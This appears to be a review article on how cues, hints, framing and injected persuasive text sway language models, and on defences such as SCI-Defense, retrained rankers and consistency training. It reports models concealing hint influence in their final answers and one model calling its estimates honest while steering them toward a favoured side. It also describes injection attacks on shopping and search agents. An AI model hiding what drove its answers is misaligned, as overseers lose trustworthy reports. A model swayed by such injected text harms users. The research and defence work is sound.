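Even if reasoning doesn't stop a cue from working, it could help a reader notice the cue's influence. Early models offered little such help. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models such as GPT-3.5 followed a suggested answer and then wrote an explanation that never mentioned the suggestion.

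Chua and Evans found that reasoning models more often acknowledge the cues that influence their answers. In one test, the researchers added a note that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer, then looked only at cases where the model switched to that answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59% of these cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. The rate depended heavily on the cue. When a black square marked the correct answers in earlier examples and then a possibly wrong option in the real question, the three reasoning models described its influence only 17% to 35% of the time. They almost never cited a user's "Are you sure?" as the reason for changing their answer.

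Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended such tests to 12 open reasoning models and 41,832 runs, with hints that always pointed to a wrong option. The hints changed 10,276 answers. The table shows how often the reasoning acknowledged the hint in those cases, as measured by two methods. In the first, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint. The second searched for telltale words, such as "professor", and then sent only the unclear cases to a panel of models.

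| Hint | Claude as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor's opinion | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| An answer key in the question's metadata | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor's row shows how much the method matters. A model can mention the professor in its reasoning without saying that the professor's opinion decided its answer. Differences in method and in the hints themselves probably also explain why DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 75% in this study but 39% in tests by Chen and colleagues in 2025. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer in those earlier tests, the model mentioned the hint only 25% of the time.

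People who see only the final answer learn much less. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) examined cases where a model followed a hint. Words related to the hint appeared in both the thinking and the answer in 32.4% of these cases, only in the thinking in 55.4%, and in neither in 11.8%. GPT-OSS-120B used such words in its thinking in 93% of its 819 cases, but never in its final answers. These figures are rough, because some of the search words, such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", can easily appear for other reasons. The search words for the professor's opinion are more specific, and 58.8% of those cases mentioned it in both the thinking and the answer.

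*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) reports a lower rate for 11 models tested in December 2025, which mentioned a hint in 20.7% of runs. This rate isn't comparable with the others because it includes runs where the hint had no effect and the model may have had no reason to mention it. When asked afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, the models said yes 99.4% of the time. Mehta takes this as a sign that they had chosen not to report it, but the hint was still in the conversation, so they may have noticed it only when asked.

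Telling models to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100%. But the models also reported hints in 68.2% of prompts that had none, their accuracy fell by 15.9 points, and they followed the real hints more often.

Many newer models ignore planted hints, so *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used a cue that still works on them. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes, and added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. The threshold was the model's own median estimate without the donation note, and each side was the good one in half the tests, so any anchoring cancelled out. An unaffected model's estimates would fall on the good side 50% of the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did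 so about 90% of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 did so 58% of the time.

Gemini's reasoning often included explicit statements that it was aiming for the good cause. Claude's reasoning mentioned the bet but often described the estimate as honest, while revising the figures until the total fell on the favoured side. No single answer can be proved biased, but the pattern across many answers shows that many of these claims of honesty were false. The result may not carry over to ordinary framing, because the bet gives a model a reason to prefer one answer, which a stray number or a flattering phrase doesn't. It does show that a calculation can look careful and still reach the answer the cue favours.

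It also shows why a simple correlation with reasoning length can mislead. In most models, longer reasoning was associated with less bias. But the models tended to reason longer when their first estimate fell on the bad side than when it fell on the good side. The longest chains therefore included more cases that started on the bad side, even if the extra reasoning did nothing to reduce bias.

### Which effects does reasoning weaken?

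Reasoning often helps a model resist a source cue when the question has a right answer. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, told models that a Stanford professor had suggested a wrong option. The table shows how often this led models to change an answer they had got right.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 83.9% | 20.7% |
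| GPT-3.5 | 77.3% | 44.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.7% | 18.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.4% | 23.3% |
| o3-mini | 21.8% | 11.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Claude was the exception. All six models are now old. On moral dilemmas and other questions without a right answer, the models followed the cue much more often, with or without reasoning.

Reasoning can also lead a model towards the cue. Feng and colleagues tracked three open models' internal preference between the original answer and the suggested one, and found that it shifted during reasoning. When it moved towards the suggestion, the reasoning often contained calculation errors, invented facts or one-sided arguments. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) found that agreement with a user's wrong suggestion builds up gradually in four small reasoning models. Joswin and colleagues report that step-by-step reasoning didn't reliably recover answers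 lost to a physician's hint, and often produced a confident justification for the hinted option.

Whether reasoning reduces position bias also depends on the question. Step-by-step reasoning usually reduced the effect of option order in exam questions, and thinking nearly removed the effect of document order in two DeepSeek models. But *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that asking four small models to reason first strengthened position bias in choices that depend on a model's attitude to risk. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and Qwen3 8B's changed from 0.31 to −1.14, so it began to favour the other position. The models' choices also became more predictable overall, which may account for part of the increase.

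Emotional stories made little difference to two reasoning models that had rules to apply. In *The Paradox of Robustness* (2026), such stories shifted DeepSeek-R1's decisions by −3.3 points and o3-mini's by +0.7, and neither shift was statistically significant. The intervals allow for true shifts of about 10 points. The paper concludes that reasoning didn't change the models' vulnerability, so the clear rules may have protected them more than the reasoning did.

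There is little evidence that reasoning removes anchoring when the anchor could pass for a hint. Thinking models still anchored on about a third of Huang and colleagues' two-step questions, and in Kraishan's study the anchor's effect did not shrink with more thinking.

The same limit would explain why an added line swayed GPT-5 and o3 in Cherep and colleagues' simulated shop mainly when the products matched in rating and price. The models then had no real difference to reason about, so the added line was often the best reason to choose one product over another.

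## How can a system be tested and protected?

A company can test whether praise sways its shopping agent by running an experiment that rules out other explanations. The defence it needs depends on whether the problem comes from the wording of a question, the pages that sellers write, the order of the documents or the model's training.

### A test procedure

The company should start by writing matched tests. It could take 40 pairs of similar accounting programs and write two versions of each comparison, one praising the first program and one praising the second. If anything else differs between the versions, the agent may be responding to that instead. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, a study of high-stakes decisions, two annotators checked that the gain and loss wordings of all 240 scenarios described the same decision with the same consequences. Some tests should also include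 praise for a program that really is better. If the cue always favours the worse option, an agent that ignores all cues will look the same as one that weighs them well.

The second step is to add a placebo cue, a neutral sentence of the same length and in the same place as the praise. Otherwise the company may attribute an effect to the praise that any extra sentence would have, as with GPT-4o in the equal-price trials.

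Third, the company should balance positions, so that each program comes first half the time and receives the praise half the time. In a multiple-choice test, the cue should name each letter equally often. Even then, a fixed preference for one letter can look like resistance, because a model that always answers D seems to resist every hint that names another letter. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained a small Gemma model to ignore hints, and it began to answer D to more than half of the questions that had no hint. For hints just after the answer options, the training appeared to remove 54% of the model's hint-following, but a stricter count that allowed for the preference gave 18%.

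The fourth step is to repeat each run, because a model can give different answers to an identical prompt. In a follow-up to the high-stakes study, three models gave conflicting answers in 7.1% of comparisons when the wording stayed the same and in 34.3% when it changed from gain to loss. The first figure is needed to judge how much of the second was noise. The company should also record the answer a user would see. Gupta and colleagues found that reading the answer from the first token alone gave a different result on up to a fifth of prompts.

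Fifth, the company should count items, not calls, as independent. Running 40 product pairs 25 times each makes 1,000 calls, but repeated answers about one pair tend to agree. With $n$ items, $m$ runs of each and a correlation $\rho$ between runs of the same item, the number of independent observations is roughly:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

If $\rho$ is 0.8, the 1,000 calls give about as much information as 50 independent ones. The margin of error on a 50% share is then about 14 points, not the 3 points that 1,000 independent answers would give. Adding product pairs would narrow this margin, while more runs on the same pairs would barely change it. The high-stakes study accounted for the correlation in its confidence intervals by resampling whole scenarios, keeping all the answers to a scenario together.

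Finally, the company should report the direction of the shift as well as its size. In the high-stakes study, switching from gain to loss wording moved the models' self-rated confidence by an average of 0.70 points in either direction on a five-point scale, but the net change was a rise of 0.35. About three quarters of the total movement was upwards. Reporting only the 0.70 would hide that pattern, and reporting only the 0.35 would make the answers look more stable than they were.

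### Stating both probabilities

The scenarios in *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* cover health care, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights. Each describes someone considering an action with a 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% chance of success. The gain wording gives the chance of the good outcome, the loss wording gives the chance that it won't happen, and a third wording is neutral. The full set has 2,880 prompts. Seven models answered "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk from 1 to 5.

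The answer changed between the gain and loss wordings in 32.4% of 6,644 comparisons. The rate was 63% in GPT-4o-mini, 33% in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29% in GPT-4.1-mini, 23% in Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 22% in Qwen3-VL-235B. Only 0.63% of comparisons went from "yes" to "no" or the reverse. Most changes were from "uncertain" under the gain wording to "no" under the loss wording (1,301 cases) or from "yes" to "uncertain" (681), so at least 92% of changes made the advice less favourable under the loss wording.

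Loss wording also raised the models' average risk rating by 0.285 points. The rise was 0.535 when the chance of success was 20% and 0.109 when it was 80%, perhaps because loss wording puts a large number next to the bad outcome in the first case and a small one in the second. Three people who didn't know which wording a model had seen also judged its response to present more risk after loss wording.

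The researchers then tested two remedies on GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, using 32 scenarios rewritten in a conversational style. The first remedy was to state both probabilities, such as a 60% chance of success and a 40% chance of failure. The second was a warning prompt that told the model to work out the complementary probability and base its advice on the underlying odds.

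| Prompt | Answer changed | Mean risk shift |
|---|---|---|
| Conversational, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.363 |
| Warning | 22.8% | 0.154 |
| Both probabilities stated | 6.7% | −0.010 |

When the prompt included both probabilities, answers changed about as often as they did when the same wording was repeated. Druckman's experiment with people had the same result. For models, this is largely expected, because stating both probabilities gives the model nearly the same text whichever wording the user chose. That also makes it a good defence, since it doesn't rely on the model to resist the framing.

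Stating both the chance that something happens and the chance that it doesn't requires a yes-or-no outcome with a clear probability. It can't do much about a label like "industry-standard", which gives no probability to restate. A similar remedy, restating the numbers before an anchoring question, had little effect in Kraishan's test. More consistent advice also isn't necessarily better, and most of the scenarios have no agreed right answer.

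### Detecting persuasive text

A shopping platform can't restate every sales pitch in neutral terms as easily as it can restate a probability, but it can look for pages that argue unusually hard. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, have a language model score each listing from 0 to 1 on five persuasion devices:

- **Authority:** piled-up certifications or expert endorsements.
- **Social proof:** inflated customer numbers or claims that everyone is buying.
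- **Scarcity and urgency:** manufactured pressure to buy now.
- **Comparative claims:** attacks on rivals.
- **Narrative purposiveness:** a story or chain of reasoning that leads the reader to a verdict.

The system combines the five scores $s_j$, but the highest one, $m$, usually decides the result. With fixed weights $w_j$, the total is:

$$S = \max\Big(\sum_j w_j s_j,\; 0.5 + 0.6\,(m - 0.65)\Big) \quad \text{if } m \ge 0.65$$

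Below 0.65, only the weighted sum counts, and the system flags a listing when $S$ reaches 0.55. A top score of 0.7 gives 0.53, which is too low on its own, while 0.8 gives 0.59. One device used forcefully is therefore enough to flag a listing, and the platform can tell the seller which one it was. The system also runs two simpler checks, one for garbled text and one for pages stuffed with search terms. The platform moves flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking without changing any listing's text.

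Yu and colleagues tested SCI-Defense on 576 searches, 480 for Amazon products and 96 for web pages. For each search, an automated attacker added text to one item and repeatedly rewrote it to push the item up the ranking. One type of attack added step-by-step reasoning in favour of the item, and the other added customer-style reviews. SCI-Defense detected 89.6% of the reasoning attacks and 96.2% of the review attacks, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted an item into the top three.

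Detection was much weaker on web pages, at 50% for reasoning attacks and 77% for review attacks. It was weaker still for the writing closest to saturation. The system flagged only 2.1% of descriptions rewritten in an authoritative tone and 2.7% of those with added statistics, compared with 70% of those with invented quotations. The authoritative rewrites hardly moved the ranking in this test, so missing them did little harm. But a confident tone might matter more when the products are nearly identical.

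The attacks were also much longer than honest listings, and a simple length check caught 87% of reasoning attacks and 80% of review attacks with about the same rate of false alarms. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest listings, the length check no longer worked, but the persuasion scores still separated most attacks from honest text. However, the shortened attacks that still worked mostly scored below the threshold. The same model, GPT-4o-mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the persuasion, which may have made the attacks easier to recognise, although GPT-4o agreed with its decisions on 98.9% of a sample. The paper lists an affiliation with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system, so an independent test would be useful.

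The alternative is to change every listing before the model reads it. In a smaller test, cutting every description to 500 characters blocked 104 of 105 successful attacks, the same number as SCI-Defense, and paraphrasing every listing in neutral language blocked 98. Cutting pushed 4.5% of all honest items out of the top three and paraphrasing pushed out 4.0%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

Against the milder rewrites, paraphrasing blocked 35 of the 51 that had succeeded, and SCI-Defense blocked 10. Paraphrasing also removed 30 of the 44 items that had reached the top three after harmless changes of style, which Yu and colleagues count as a drawback. A buyer might disagree, because an item that needs a certain style to reach the top three perhaps shouldn't be there. Hiding source names also changes the input, but it hides reputations that a buyer may have good reason to use.

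### The base rate

A false-positive rate of 1.2% sounds low, but most listings on a real platform are presumably honest. Suppose 50 of 10,000 listings are manipulated and the system catches 90% of them. It raises 45 true alarms. It also flags 1.2% of the 9,950 honest listings, which is about 119. The share of alarms that are correct is:

$$\frac{45}{45 + 119} \approx 27\%$$

If the platform demoted every flagged listing automatically, it would punish more than two honest sellers for each manipulator it stopped. With 164 alarms, it could instead have a person check each one. If 500 of the 10,000 listings were manipulated, the same system would raise 450 true alarms and 114 false ones, so about 80% would be correct. A platform therefore needs to estimate how common manipulation is before it decides how to respond to alarms.

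A lower threshold would make the problem worse. At Yu and colleagues' more sensitive setting, the system catches about 97% of attacks but flags 2.5% of honest texts. In the first example, that means 48 or 49 true alarms and about 249 false ones. Honest listings often mention certifications, so dropping the authority score would have cut false positives from 1.2% to 0.5% without missing any more of the main attacks. But that result comes from the test data, and the change might let through attacks that rely on fake experts.

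### Defending search answers

A system that writes answers from web pages can also filter pages before the model reads them. *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) paired each query with ten relevant pages, one of them rewritten by one of seven optimization methods. The rewriting was meant to keep the facts and change only the presentation. A ranking program picked five of the ten pages, and a model wrote an answer from them.

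Their defence has two parts. They retrained the ranking program to place the original page and another honest page above the rewritten one. They also gave the model written guidance on using sources, which another model had compiled by comparing successful and failed defences. Across five models, the share of answers that used the rewritten page fell from 50.3% to 6.2%. A filter for unnatural text lowered the share only to 50.0%, and a prompt warning the model about manipulated sources lowered it only to 47.0%.

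The table shows the results for GPT-5.5. The last column compares the model's use of honest pages with its use of them when none of the ten pages had been manipulated.

| Defence | Answers using the rewritten page | Use of honest pages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 89.7% |
| Warning prompt | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Written guidance only | 10.4% | 78.0% |
| Retrained ranking only | 10.1% | 98.8% |
| Ranking and guidance | 5.0% | 86.7% |

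The warning made GPT-5.5 use fewer sources of every kind. Retraining the ranking program avoided this drop, probably because another honest page replaced the one it removed.

However, the study's "attack success rate" counts every answer that used the rewritten page, and a relevant, accurate page would presumably have been used in some answers before the rewrite. The effect of the manipulation is the 50.3% minus the original page's rate. If the original rate was 30%, for instance, cutting the rewritten page's rate to 6.2% would remove the unfair advantage but also penalize the page's owner. That penalty would be hard to justify for an honest writer whose pages naturally contain many statistics and citations.

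### Averaging over orders

The most direct way to deal with position bias is to ask the same question with the items in several different orders and average the results. For an option $A$ and $m$ orders:

$$\bar{p}(A) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(A \mid \text{order } j)$$

Suppose an agent chooses product A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% of the time when it comes second. The average is 60%, so the agent still prefers A once the effect of order cancels out.

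Each additional order requires another call to the model. Two items have two possible orders, five have 120, and ten have more than 3.6 million. Rotating ten items so that each appears once in every position takes only ten calls, but most items keep the same neighbours. Random orders also work, but halving the sampling error takes four times as many calls. Averaging can't recover a fact that the model finds in only one of the ten positions, because the nine failures outweigh the one success.

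Attention sorting tries to move the useful document to the end of the input, where many models use information best. When the model starts its answer, a program adds up how much attention each document receives. It then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, and can repeat the process several times. However, a document may receive attention because of its position rather than its content.

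Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested whether correcting for position would make a single sort enough. They assumed that most documents are irrelevant, so the attention those documents receive shows the effect of position alone. One version of the correction subtracts this expected attention $b(p_i)$ at position $p_i$ from the attention $a_i$ that document $i$ receives:

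$$s_i = a_i - b(p_i)$$

In an invented example, a document near the end receives attention of 0.10, where 0.09 is normal for that position, and one in the middle receives 0.05, where 0.01 is normal. Sorting by raw attention ranks the document near the end first. Subtracting the normal values leaves scores of 0.01 and 0.04, so the document in the middle ranks first instead.

The table shows accuracy on 600 questions, each with about 28,000 tokens of documents and a single document containing the answer.

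| Method | Llama 2 7B, 32K version | Llama 2 7B, YaRN version |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One corrected sort | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction did not help the first model, because a single ordinary sort already put the right document almost at the end. It improved the second model's result by 8.7 points but closed only 37% of the gap to five sorts, each of which requires generating another answer. Tang and colleagues chose the settings using the same questions they reported results on, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. Both models are old, and an automated research system ran the experiments and wrote most of the paper.

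Attention sorting also requires access to a model's internal values, which commercial services rarely provide. Because it ranks documents by how much attention the model gives them, it could put a persuasive or misleading page in the best position. The experiment couldn't test this, since only one document in each input was relevant.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Developers can also try to make the model itself less responsive. Consistency training teaches a model to respond in the same way with and without an irrelevant cue. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared two forms of it at Google DeepMind. In the first, the model answers a plain question, and the developers train it to give that same answer when the user also suggests a wrong one. In the second, they train its internal activations on the prompt with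 the suggestion to match those on the plain prompt. If $h$ is an activation in the model being trained and $h_0$ is the matching one in the original model, the quantity to minimise is:

$$\text{average of } \left\lVert h(\text{with cue}) - h_0(\text{without cue}) \right\rVert^2$$

The average covers every layer and the tokens after the cue, which are the same in both prompts. The table shows how often three models avoided a user's wrong suggestion, followed by their accuracy without any suggestion on MMLU, a general-knowledge test.

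| Model and measure | Before | Outputs matched | Activations matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, avoids suggestion | 48.9% | 61.7% | 64.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MMLU | 61.0% | 61.6% | 58.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B, avoids suggestion | 67.8% | 79.5% | 80.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | 81.4% | 82.3% | 83.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoids suggestion | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU | 90.3% | 89.1% | 87.8% |

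The gains were clear in the Gemma models and small in Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions. The target answers should come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers written by the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo, its MMLU score fell to 66.4%.

These tests used only wrong suggestions, so a model that ignored every suggestion would score best. Irpan and colleagues warn that a model might learn to ignore too much.

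### What the training takes away

Gupta and colleagues tested for that loss in two small models. They compared four kinds of consistency training, including the two above and rate matching, which rewards the model for choosing the suggested letter equally often with and without the suggestion. They took questions that a model got wrong on its own and added a hint naming either the right answer or a different wrong answer. The table shows how often the model followed each hint before and after training.

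| Model and training | Correct hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, outputs | 62% → 6% | 57% → 5% |
| Gemma 2 2B, activations | 66% → 9% | 58% → 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, outputs | 63% → 24% | 57% → 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, activations | 66% → 18% | 57% → 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rate matching | 58% → 5% | 56% → 5% |

Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones. This is unsurprising on these questions, because the model couldn't answer them unaided and the prompt didn't indicate how reliable the hint was, so the model had little basis for telling good hints from bad. A model could still be selective by following hints only when its own answer is uncertain. To test this, the researchers compared wrong hints on questions the model could answer with correct hints on questions it couldn't. In most cases, the correct hints lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as the wrong ones,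 so the training hadn't made the models selective in this way either.

Whether the loss matters depends on the hints the model will receive. Only about 20% of the training hints were right, roughly what random guessing would achieve on a question with four or five options, so ignoring such hints is sensible. The same habit would be harmful in a hospital where competent physicians wrote most of the notes. Gupta and colleagues tried changing the training answers to reflect whether a hint was right, but this mostly weakened the whole effect.

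The protection also depended on the hint's position. In the original training, the hint always came before the question. Matching activations removed 93% of Llama's tendency to follow wrong hints in that position, but only 7% when the hint came at the end of the prompt. Matching outputs made Llama *more* likely to follow a wrong hint at the end. An attacker could exploit this by moving the hint. When the researchers varied the hint's position in training, matching outputs also worked at the end, but in Llama the protection at the beginning fell by half. Rate matching was the most effective method across positions in Llama, removing 97% of the tendency at the beginning and 62% at the end.

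Training a model to resist pressure can also make it less responsive to real evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained models to keep correct answers under pressure. To test them, they had the models answer a question, then either pushed back without giving a reason or supplied a reference note containing the evidence. On a fact-checking dataset, training made Llama 3.1 8B give in to pressure 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also made the model use the note to correct a wrong answer 53.7 points less often. When the user presented the same evidence as a personal claim, corrections fell by 48.9 points.

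The trade-off didn't always occur. On questions about obscure people and things, the same training made Llama better at resisting pressure and at using evidence. Ma and colleagues also trained models on both goals together, which removed the loss on the fact-checking dataset. But in 7 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, joint training didn't improve both behaviours. Removing an authority direction from a model's activations may involve a similar trade-off.

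Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers instead of giving it answers to copy. Each training question had two options and a claim about which one most people chose. The claim was right half the time, so following it gave no benefit on average. The model gained points for correct answers and lost points for following a wrong claim. Training raised Qwen3 4B's accuracy on questions with misleading cues from 70.1% to 83.3%, and the gains extended to appeals to authority, which were not used in training.

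Much of that gain may come from answering better in general. On 246 validation questions, Qwen3's accuracy without a cue rose from 66% to 81%. With an appeal to authority, it rose from 70% to 89% when the authority was right and from 61% to 74% when the authority was wrong. The gap between right and wrong authorities grew from 9 points to 15. With so few questions, that increase could be due to chance, but one would expect little or no gap if the model had learned to ignore authority. Wang and colleagues also tested prompts that told the model to avoid bias, and these cut Qwen3's accuracy without a cue to 41%. That is worse than guessing between two options, so the prompts may have disrupted the answer format as well as the reasoning.

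Consistency training can also reinforce a fault the model already has, because the training target comes from the model's own behaviour. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, applied it to models they had deliberately trained to misbehave. The consistency training reduced some faults but made sycophancy worse. They advise developers to reduce sycophancy before consistency training and to test the model again afterwards.
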